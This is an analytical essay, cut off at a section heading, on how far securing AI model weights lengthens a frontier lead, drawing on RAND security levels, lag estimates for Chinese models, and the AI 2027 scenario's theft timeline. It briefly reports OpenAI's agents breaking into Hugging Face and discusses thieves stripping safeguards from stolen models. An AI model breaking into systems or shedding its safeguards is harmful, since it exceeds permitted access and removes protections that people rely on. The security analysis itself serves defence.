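# How much securing model weights lengthens a frontier AI lead

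## What a lead consists of and what weight security protects

The company that trained the world's most capable AI model can lose its lead over competitors in several ways. A rival may build an equal model on its own, read the leader's published research, hire the leader's staff, study the answers the leader's product gives, or steal the model itself, which is a computer file. Developers and governments can make theft harder, but whether that is worth the effort and expense depends on how many months longer rivals would take to catch up if nobody could copy the leader's model.

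### Model weights

A language model converts text into numbers and combines them with billions of other numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for each word that could come next. Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless. The training program compares the model's predictions with the words that actually follow in real text, then adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. It repeats this over an enormous body of text, and later rounds also use graded answers and solved problems. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, uses "weights" to mean everything a model learns in this way.

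Producing a model's weights is expensive. RAND (2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took thousands of GPU-years of computing (a GPU is the kind of chip developers use to train models). It also cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The resulting weights take up terabytes of storage, which a few disk drives can hold.

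Someone with a copy of the weights also needs inference compute and the model's architecture to use it. Inference compute is the computing power for running a trained model, and RAND put its cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) at 2024 prices. The architecture is the plan of which numbers combine with which, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. The thief does not have to repeat the training, and the owner cannot take back the copy. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

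### The parts of a lead

A developer's lead consists of its finished models, its methods (the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper), its training data, the people who can make the methods work, and its computing power. Weight security means the measures that stop outsiders and insiders from copying the weights of a closed or unreleased model. It protects the finished models but does almost nothing to protect the rest.

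*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that methods are held in code, documents and researchers' heads. Securing the server that holds the weights therefore does little to protect the methods, although someone who has the weights can infer some of the methods from them. Employees can resign and join a competitor. Training data often come from public websites or commercial sellers, which a rival can also use. Chips, buildings and electricity cannot leak, so a rival that lacks computing power has to buy or build its own.

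RAND gives two reasons why so much AI security work has focused on weights. First, the computing, data and methods behind a model all end up in its weights, so one theft captures the product of the whole effort. Second, weights are comparatively easy to guard. The file is very large, and most people who work with a model never need to read it out in full, whereas an architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember and many employees have to know it. This second reason concerns where defence is practical, and it does not show that a lead is most often lost through weights.

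Even for the finished model, weight security offers only partial protection. A rival with an ordinary customer account can collect a model's answers and train another model on them, a practice called distillation, without access to the weights. RAND lists distillation as a threat, and some of its recommended measures limit or filter queries, but a developer that sells access to a model has to let customers see its answers. Weight security also can't protect a model once the developer has published its weights.

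A single security rating for a company can mislead, because a laboratory might protect its weights well but its algorithmic secrets badly. A rival with enough chips could then use those secrets to follow closely without stealing a model. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, rates the security of weights and algorithmic secrets separately.

### Lead as time and lead as capability

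People use "lead" for two quantities. One is the number of months between the leader reaching a level of capability and a rival reaching it. The other is the capability gap between their best models on a given day.

A rival with a lag of L months has the capability the leader had L months ago. If C(t) is the leader's capability at time t, the gap in capability is C(t) − C(t − L). If capability rises by a steady r points a month, the gap is r × L. When progress speeds up, the gap therefore widens even if the lag stays the same.

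The effect is larger where capability grows by doubling. The British government's assessment, as *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay of 2026, reports it, is that capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, against every eight months before. Take a rival eight months behind. At the older pace the leader's score on such a measure is twice the rival's; at the newer pace it is four times the rival's. (What "four times" means in practice depends on the measure, and a test with a maximum score will hide the difference altogether once both models come near the top.)

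The lag can also be long when the gap is small. Suppose a leader reaches some level in January and then makes no progress, because it has paused training or run into a technical difficulty. A rival that reaches that level in December has a lag of eleven months, even though the gap was almost nothing by November.

Nobody can know how many months today's lead will turn out to be until a rival catches up with the leader's current model. For now, one can measure only how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level, which equals the present lead only if the rival keeps the same pace. Counting from a model's release date also understates the lead by any time the developer spent using the model internally before releasing it.

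### Baseline lag

The baseline lag is how far behind the leader a rival would be under perfect weight security, if it never obtained the leader's weights. Its other routes would be unchanged, so it could still read papers, hire people, learn from outputs and do its own research. This baseline is needed to estimate what weight security adds.

Suppose the leader finishes a model in January and the rival, using only those other routes, would match it in September, a baseline lag of eight months. If the rival instead steals the weights in March and can run them at once, its lag for that level of capability is two months, so security good enough to prevent the theft would have preserved six months of the lead. If no theft would have succeeded anyway, the extra security would not have lengthened the lead.

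Protecting the weights cannot make a lead longer than the rival's baseline lag. In the example, the leader loses its lead in September however much it spends on guards and isolated networks. Weight security can therefore contribute much more when rivals would need years to catch up without stealing the weights than when they would need only a few months.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from a 2024 RAND report by Nevo and colleagues. They interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people from frontier AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation. Each security level (SL) is the protection needed against the corresponding class. In the class descriptions below, the budgets are upper limits for a single operation and exclude any infrastructure the attacker already has.

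| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | People | Duration | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million |
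| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

The SL3 row includes both disgruntled employees and crime syndicates. An employee has far less money and skill than a syndicate but starts from inside, and RAND groups the two because defending against either takes a similar investment. In a contest between states, the step from SL3 to SL4 matters most, because the most capable nations can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year but reserve SL5-type operations for a handful of targets.

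The definition of SL5 is worded more weakly than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of them.

RAND also lists measures that should roughly achieve each level, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below. SL5 would change how a company works. Except where a model is serving users, its weights would sit on a network with no outside connection, under rules that prevent even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. Protection would match what the American government requires for its most closely held secrets. The company would make its own software and hardware or get them from extremely reliable suppliers. There would be eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3 and four at SL4. If a critical system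 broke down, security would still take priority over restoring it.

RAND concluded in 2024 that achieving SL5 "is currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo and colleagues thought the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. SL5 is especially hard to achieve for models that interact with the internet, as commercial ones do. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a facility that could be built today with proven technology, but its limited connectivity and fixed software suit it more to national security work and pilot projects than to general use. An internal model with few users is easier to isolate than a product with millions. This helps protect a lead, because a developer's newest capabilities, which rivals are least likely to have matched, tend to be in its internal models.

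The experts disagreed about the upper security levels. Some held that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether the number of people with access to the weights has to fall to the low tens, and about how much such measures would reduce productivity. Lost productivity affects the length of a lead because if tighter security delays the leader's research by a month and its rivals carry on as before, the lead shrinks by about a month. That loss has to be subtracted from whatever time the security gains.

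The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from the laboratories, who are drafting a roadmap and a standard for SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it.

### Where the laboratories stand

Estimates of the laboratories' current security levels are informed guesses. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier laboratories were at the end of SL2 and on their way to SL3, that perhaps a few of the most advanced were starting on SL4, and that some were "at a much lower security point". She co-leads the SL5 task force and so knows the field well, but she said that this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated such figures publicly.

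The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* assesses AI companies' claims about their own security. According to the post, Google DeepMind's claim to have SL2 security is credible, but xAI's claim that it can stop a motivated non-state attacker, roughly the SL3 standard, is not. OpenAI does not say which attackers it can keep out, and the post's guess is that its security is slightly above SL2.

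*Closing the AI Security Gap*, which dates from after April 2026, is more favourable and rates the frontier companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3, but it gives no method for this overall rating. It cites measures in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 that come closer to SL4, such as allowing only approved programs to run and limiting how fast data can leave the network, though Anthropic enforces that limit in the network and SL4 specifies hardware enforcement. Together, the estimates suggest a rise from about SL2 to about SL3 in a year, but different people made them by different standards, so part of the rise may be a difference of opinion.

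The same essay lists recent lapses that fit the division of a lead into parts fairly well. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about its technology. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. The first two incidents exposed information and code, and the third let outsiders use a model. The essay does not report that anyone copied weights in any of these incidents.

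The absence of a known theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. By definition, a laboratory at SL3 also lacks reliable protection against the ordinary operations of a leading intelligence service. The lags observed since 2024 may therefore not be baseline lags. If a rival stole the weights of the models concerned and used them to catch up, its true baseline lag is longer than the record shows.

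## How far behind rivals have been since 2024

The best evidence on how fast rivals catch up comes from Chinese developers, which have trailed American ones for years. Most of them publish the weights of their best models, so anyone can test those models. Estimates of their lag since 2024 mostly fall between three and ten months. Much of that spread comes from differences in which tests people use and how they count the months.

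### Counting the months

A rival model's lag is the time between the date the leader first reached that model's score and the date the rival released the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes suitable scores in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Its ECI score is 151.6, slightly above the 150.0 scored by GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. The leaders passed 151.6 on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 came out 153 days later, so it was about five months behind.

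Kimi K2.6 can also be compared with GPT-5, which is roughly as good and came out almost eight and a half months earlier. Both this lag and the five-month one are correct, but they are measured at slightly different levels of capability. Rivals took eight and a half months to reach 150.0 and only five to reach 151.6, because the leaders' scores stayed near 150 through the autumn of 2025 and then jumped. When the frontier advances in steps like this, a small change in the level chosen can change the measured lag by months.

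The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a range of 148.4 to 159.3, and Gemini 3 Pro's score, two points away from Kimi's, falls well within it. If the two models are equal, the lag should be measured from the next American model that was clearly better. If that model is OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025, the lag shrinks to a little over four months.

### Epoch's two series

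Epoch AI applied this procedure to every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averaged the results. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date. To judge significance, it randomly resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores each time. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the resamples.

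The average lag was four months. That 5% rule favors the follower, since a model counts as level even if it scores lower in 19 of 20 redraws. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

The gap in capability also suggests that four months is a low estimate. The gap averaged 8 ECI points (90% confidence interval of 7 to 11), which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two models OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At that pace, 8 points represent about eight months of the leader's progress.

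Epoch AI's earlier edition, from October 2025, put the average lag since January 2023 at three months, or about 7 points. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the three-month average covers nearly three years and the four-month average covers only five months. In late November 2026, the four-month figure was still the latest general one on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. The narrower results published after that figure show longer lags of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months in cyber capability.

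In a separate Epoch AI series comparing countries, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14, and every model at the frontier has been American. This is far longer than the three-month lag for open-weight models, although both series use the same index and cover overlapping periods. Part of the reason is that Meta's Llama models, which are American, were the best open-weight models in 2023 and much of 2024, so they shorten the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one. The Chinese series is more relevant to a contest between states.

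### Time taken to match particular models

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) doubt that one set of benchmarks can cover the whole period. Developers improve on a popular benchmark until nearly every model scores close to the maximum, and the scores no longer show which models are better. Cloutier and colleagues therefore split the record into three eras, chose benchmarks for each, and measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began the era.

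The second era began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. Technology shares fell when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but R1 was still 12.1 points behind on the SemiAnalysis composite score. An updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. The third era began with agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

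Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. I would not put much weight on a trend based on three points, and this one depends on which model marks the start of the third era. They chose Opus 4.5 because most experts say the era of reliable agents began with it, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on their benchmarks. If the third era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up time falls from 8.5 months to six, well short of halving.

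Another analysis used 17 benchmarks and found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of R1, and has grown since. It is unclear whether rivals are getting faster.

### The American government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models. It evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and did not estimate the lag in months, but its scores allow a rough bound. The model scored below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on all three benchmarks of agentic work. Opus 4 was more than five months old when Kimi K2 Thinking came out, so the lag on those tasks was longer than that. But on one set of competition mathematics problems, Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5, which was then three months old.

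In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, CAISI (2026) did estimate a lag, of about eight months. It adapted item response theory, a method for scoring exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI found the abilities that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then drew a trend line through the leading models of each country. The American line runs about eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

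On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have odds of about 14 to 1.

CAISI also describes DeepSeek V4 Pro as similar to GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. As with Kimi K2.6, the eight months run from when the leader first reached that level. Counting from November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro moved the frontier past GPT-5, would give about five months. The choice of starting date therefore explains some of the difference between CAISI's eight months and Epoch's four.

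Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, a lag of about six months. SemiAnalysis also found a six-month lag between the two models using largely different benchmarks, which makes this one of the better-supported estimates.

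The developers' own results are much more favorable. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7, which was then two months old, and Opus 4.8.

### Objections to CAISI's method

The eight-month estimate leans on a few tests. CAISI reported nine benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and on six of them the model was ahead of Opus 4.6 or within five percentage points of it. It fell far behind on the other three:

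| Benchmark | Type of task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises | 32% | 46% | 71% |

CAISI gives equal weight to five domains, and only one of its nine tests, ARC-AGI-2, measures abstract reasoning. A different weighting could noticeably change the estimated lag. The method also assigns each model a single ability level, which poorly describes a model that is near the frontier in mathematics but far from it in software engineering. CAISI estimated the hacking score from only part of the test, and outsiders can't check PortBench because CAISI keeps it private. CAISI also has a potential conflict of interest because it belongs to one of the two competing governments.

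CAISI's closest reply is that it committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than picking them by their results. It held computing budgets and agent software constant across models, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science benchmark to rule out a faulty installation. This answers the charge of cherry-picking well, but it doesn't settle how the benchmarks should be weighted. The results listed for GLM-5.2 include no test of abstract reasoning, so the fall in the lag from eight months to six may reflect a change in the tests as well as a better Chinese model.

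### Public and private benchmarks

Developers can train on a public benchmark's questions, either deliberately or because the questions have spread across the web, or on tasks that closely resemble them. Private benchmarks make this harder. For each benchmark, the 17-benchmark analysis set score thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one, which gave about 110 measurements. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, so the public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two.

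Epoch AI gives the same problem as one reason why four months may be too short. But the private figure is also biased, and several of its biases tend to overstate the lag. People who run private tests often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. Some private questions have also been exposed to the developers of closed models. CAISI avoids the hosting problem by running the open models on its own cloud servers. Its estimates of six and eight months fall between the public and private ranges.

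### The choice of index

The follower looks much closer on some indices than on others. On 5 October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model 3% behind on LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic.

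Less than two months later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, which is 28% lower. New releases explain some of this ninefold increase in the gap over eight weeks, but most of it comes from measuring the gap differently. Artificial Analysis had also recently changed its method. Converting either percentage into months requires knowing when the leader had the follower's score.

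Ahmed also cites Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and suggests that the lag could grow to nine. In December 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the best Chinese models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. There is no sign in these late figures that the lag collapsed during 2026.

### Release dates and unreleased models

All these measurements use release dates, so they miss the time that developers keep finished models to themselves. If the leader holds its model back for *h* months before release and the rival holds its own back for *k* months, then

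lag between finished models = lag between releases + *h* − *k*.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Assuming that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, they estimate that Claude Fable 5 was released about 114 days later. If a rival released its equivalent one month after finishing it, a 114-day delay would add almost three months to the measured lag.

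Cloutier and colleagues raise this point as a possible objection to their finding that catch-up times are falling, and answer that long delays are nothing new. That is a fair defence of the trend, but a long-standing delay still makes the lead look shorter than it is in every period.

Epoch AI's comparison omits some models because it can score only those with enough public results. Leading laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but the known release delays at American companies are long enough that the lag between the best existing models is probably longer than the lag between the best released ones.

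### The reception of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and for a few days many people thought the American lead had gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* cited the usual estimates of a lead of six to 12 months, including CAISI's eight, but suggested that it might have collapsed. Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's flagship since June, on a test of front-end coding, which means building the parts of websites and programs that users see. In a broader ranking of text answers, it beat Claude Opus 4.8, the previous flagship, and cost 40% less.

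Kimi K3 also ranked near the top on other general measures. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, it beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model* reported that it ranked ninth on a combined leaderboard for text and writing, where the previous Kimi model had ranked 38th.

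Kimi K3's coding rating alone implies no lag, but its score on harder mathematics implies a substantial one. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports a coding rating of 1,679 for Kimi K3 and 1,631 for Fable 5. It also reports that Kimi K3 solved about 39% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of expert-level problems. Some American models solved close to 90%. The coding rating comes from people choosing which result they prefer, so it rewards attractive work as well as difficult work.

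In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind overall, and his median guess was six. He expected it to do worse in practical use than on benchmarks, and noted that a preliminary, unofficial ECI score put it exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 may outscore it on SemiAnalysis's composite. On this evidence, Kimi K3 was a strong model that arrived roughly on schedule, and its much greater size (2.8 trillion parameters, or weights) explains a good part of the improvement.

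### Whether stolen weights explain the lags

These are baseline lags only if theft did not contribute to them. Prominent accounts of Chinese progress point to other causes. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report of 20 November, attributes much of the apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, and none of its five headline findings concerns weight theft. Axios, discussing Kimi K3, mentions Anthropic's accusations of distillation and the smuggling of American chips.

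Two such accounts are not enough to show that nobody has publicly confirmed a theft from an American frontier laboratory. That would take a search of court cases, company disclosures and government statements. The committee's report also has a classified annex, so its evidence is only partly public.

The lags also offer slight evidence that no Chinese rival has stolen and released the leader's current model. A rival that did so could catch up within weeks, yet the Chinese lag in Epoch AI's series has never fallen below four months. Releasing a stolen model would be risky too, because its owner could compare the published weights with its own. But a thief could keep the model private and use it to produce training data or speed up research. That might shorten the lag by a month or two, which would look like ordinary progress.

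Chinese developers have been matching released American models in about six months, and a reasonable range is four to eight. If they did this without stolen weights, they used methods that weight security doesn't block. Perfect security would then have preserved a lead of about six months, plus any time the leader kept its models unreleased. If there were undetected thefts, this estimate is too low.

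## What stolen weights give a rival and how long the gain lasts

A rival that steals the leader's newest model has the leader's capability as soon as it gets the model running. How much of the lead disappears depends on how the rival uses the model, how many copies it can run, and how soon its own developers would have built something as good.

Past thefts offer little guidance. Alper's Reuters report from about 1 October 2026, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, notes that few cases of stolen weights have come to light, although OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies training on their models' outputs. It covers letters in which Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on China, asked five American companies for data on every known attempt to get at their weights. Khanna warned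 that China could erase the American lead with one click. A theft could do that on the day it happened, but it is less clear how long the lead would stay erased.

### Uses of a stolen model

Someone who stole a model's weights could do much of what users of open-weight models already do, because both hold the same kind of file. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that users run these models on their own hardware, where the developer can't see what they do. In September 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could find and ban those accounts because it controls the system Claude runs on, but it couldn't do the same for users of a stolen copy.

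The thief can also remove the safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse certain requests. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". Removing them makes more of the model's existing capability usable. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's investigators turned to open-weight models because the safeguards on leading closed models had blocked their analysis as a suspected attack. A military hacking unit with a stolen model would not have to work around such refusals.

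The thief can adapt the copy to its own tools, language and purposes by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. The thief's engineers could also skip some experiments by inferring details of the architecture.

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, may affect the length of a lead more than any of this. An ordinary customer pays for each answer, risks losing the account, and usually can't see the full reasoning a model writes before it answers. A thief can generate as many answers as its computers allow and keep all the reasoning. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that a flaw in an OpenAI process let researchers move reasoning between models, which could have made it cheaper to distill a rival. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next word. A customer usually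 sees only the chosen word, but a thief with the weights can record all the probabilities and train a second model to reproduce them.

A rival that steals a model's weights could use them to transfer the model's abilities to its own models. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, calls this "take and transfer" and cites DeepSeek as a precedent. DeepSeek distilled the reasoning ability of its R1 model into smaller models that cost less to run. It had complete access to R1 because it owned the model, and a thief would have the same access to a stolen one.

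Stealing a model's weights would add more to what rivals can get from ordinary distillation if the model is unreleased, because it has no public outputs to learn from. For a released model, theft would give rivals a faster and more detailed version of the extraction that the House Homeland Security Committee describes.

### What limits the gain

The thief has to supply its own inference compute. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone of a model the size of Kimi K3 fill 2.8 terabytes of chip memory. One loaded copy can serve many users, but a thief that wants the equivalent of a large workforce needs data centres full of advanced chips.

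AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, gives figures for a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent. In June 2027 OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of its best model on 6% of its computing power and uses another 25% for experiments. DeepCent has nearly all of China's computing power, which is about half as much as OpenBrain has. If its chips worked as efficiently, 6% of its computing power would run 125,000 copies of the same model. That is still an enormous workforce, and DeepCent's more serious shortage is in computing power for the experiments those copies would propose. These numbers are guesses, but they suggest that a large state could run many copies of a stolen model and still fall behind.

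The thief also lacks the recipe for the next model. Weights don't list the training data, the order in which the developer used it, the graded tasks, or the many experiments that failed. A thief can train the stolen model further, but to build a successor from scratch it needs methods that the weights reveal only in part. *Lock Down the Labs*, part of the June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues for this reason that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe would not have helped China much. In *AI 2027*, spies bring China some of OpenBrain's methods, but China still has to train its own models after the theft.

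A stolen model falls further behind as the leader improves. Suppose the leader finishes a model at month 0, the thief gets a copy running at month *s*, and the thief's own developers would have matched it at month *L*, the baseline lag. When the copy starts running, the lag is *s* months. If the thief does nothing more with the copy, the lag then grows by a month every month until month *L*, when the thief's own model is just as good and the lag is back where it would have been without the theft. A single theft therefore shortens the lag for *L* − *s* months. With a baseline lag of six months and a copy running after one, the benefit lasts five months and shrinks throughout. It lasts longer only if the thief uses the copy to speed up its own work.

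### Open-weight models and internal models

A thief gains almost nothing by stealing a model that is no better than the best open-weight one, because it could download the open model, run it, fine-tune it and remove its safeguards without risking a diplomatic crisis. Once Z.ai had released GLM-5.2, which roughly matches GPT-5.2, a copy of GPT-5.2 had little value to a foreign state. A stolen model can still be useful if it is much better at a particular skill, even when overall scores are similar. DeepSeek V4 Pro came close to Claude Opus 4.6 on most of CAISI's tests but was well behind it in hacking, so a thief interested in hacking could still gain from stealing Opus 4.6.

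*Situational Awareness* predicted that open models would fall much further behind because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their methods. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) calls this the clearest miss among the essays' predictions. Since open models have stayed within several months of the frontier, a rival that steals a closed model already on sale gains at most several months over using an open one.

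An internal model is worth more than a released one because the thief gets it before rivals would normally start catching up. The Cipher Brief identifies two kinds that would attract a thief: future products a company is still testing, and specialised models it uses for its own AI research.

How long a thief stays ahead depends partly on when the weights are stolen. Cloutier and colleagues assumed that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in February 2026, and Claude Fable 5 followed in June. According to a comment on its blog, the forecasting group Sentinel estimated in April that an open model would reach Mythos's level on 15 December 2026, on average, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. If those dates are right, a thief who copied the finished model in February would have been ahead of every open model for ten months, and one who waited until the public release in June would have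 been ahead for six. A later Sentinel forecast, which may have used a different threshold, gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would match Fable by March 2027.

Waiting for a better model is also risky. In AI 2027, Chinese leaders think they can probably steal OpenBrain's weights only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. They could steal Agent-1, the current model, or wait for a stronger one and risk being locked out. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which OpenBrain has kept for its own research.

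### The AI 2027 Security Forecast

Dean set out the security assumptions behind this story in April 2025. He made RAND's security levels more testable. For example, a company has level 3 weight security if it has a 95% chance of stopping a crime syndicate or a hostile insider from stealing its best model within two months. He used a separate scale for research secrets.

Dean put the leading American companies at level 2 for weights in December 2024, though he thought Google might be at level 3. He assumed that about 1,000 employees at such a company could work with the weights in their daily research, which makes insiders hard to guard against. He expected little improvement during 2025, partly because DeepSeek had brought open models close to the frontier. With less to protect, companies would gain more from giving their researchers easy access. He expected the companies to reach level 3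 in 2026, because models would start speeding up AI research noticeably that year, making a lead of about six months over China worth protecting.

OpenBrain's security would not stop a leading intelligence service, and in the forecast China takes the weights in early 2027. The American government learns of the theft within a month and steps in. OpenBrain moves to security level 4, and the full move from level 3 to level 5 takes about 12 months. The table gives Dean's estimates, including his "research multiplier", which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI's help.

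| Date | OpenBrain: weight security | OpenBrain: secrets security | OpenBrain: research multiplier | DeepCent: research multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | 2 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Dec 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| Dec 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Apr 2027 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Aug 2027 | 4 | 3 | 25 | 10 |
| Dec 2027 | 5 | 5 | 1,000 | 200 |

The last two columns show how long the gain lasts in the forecast. DeepCent's multiplier is 75% of OpenBrain's just before the theft, 80% in April, soon after the theft, 40% in August, and 20% in December. Stolen weights let China keep pace for a few months, after which it falls further behind than before. In the scenario, China's slower pace is mainly due to a shortage of computing power. Dean also assumes that American cyberattacks are slowing Chinese research by 40% by December, which accounts for part of the final drop.

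Some of these assumptions rest on polls of people at AI security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. People who attend such workshops are probably more worried than average, but they also know more about the subject. The later steps have weaker support. Ten people polled in January 2025 gave a 47% chance that the government would discover a theft within a month, and a 42% chance that a very large American data centre would reach SL5 before 2028. Dean raised both estimates to fit a scenario of fast progress and then assumed that both events happen. These choices are defensible in a story that needs one definite course of events, but the forecast describes only one of many possible paths.

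### Whether a second theft would pay

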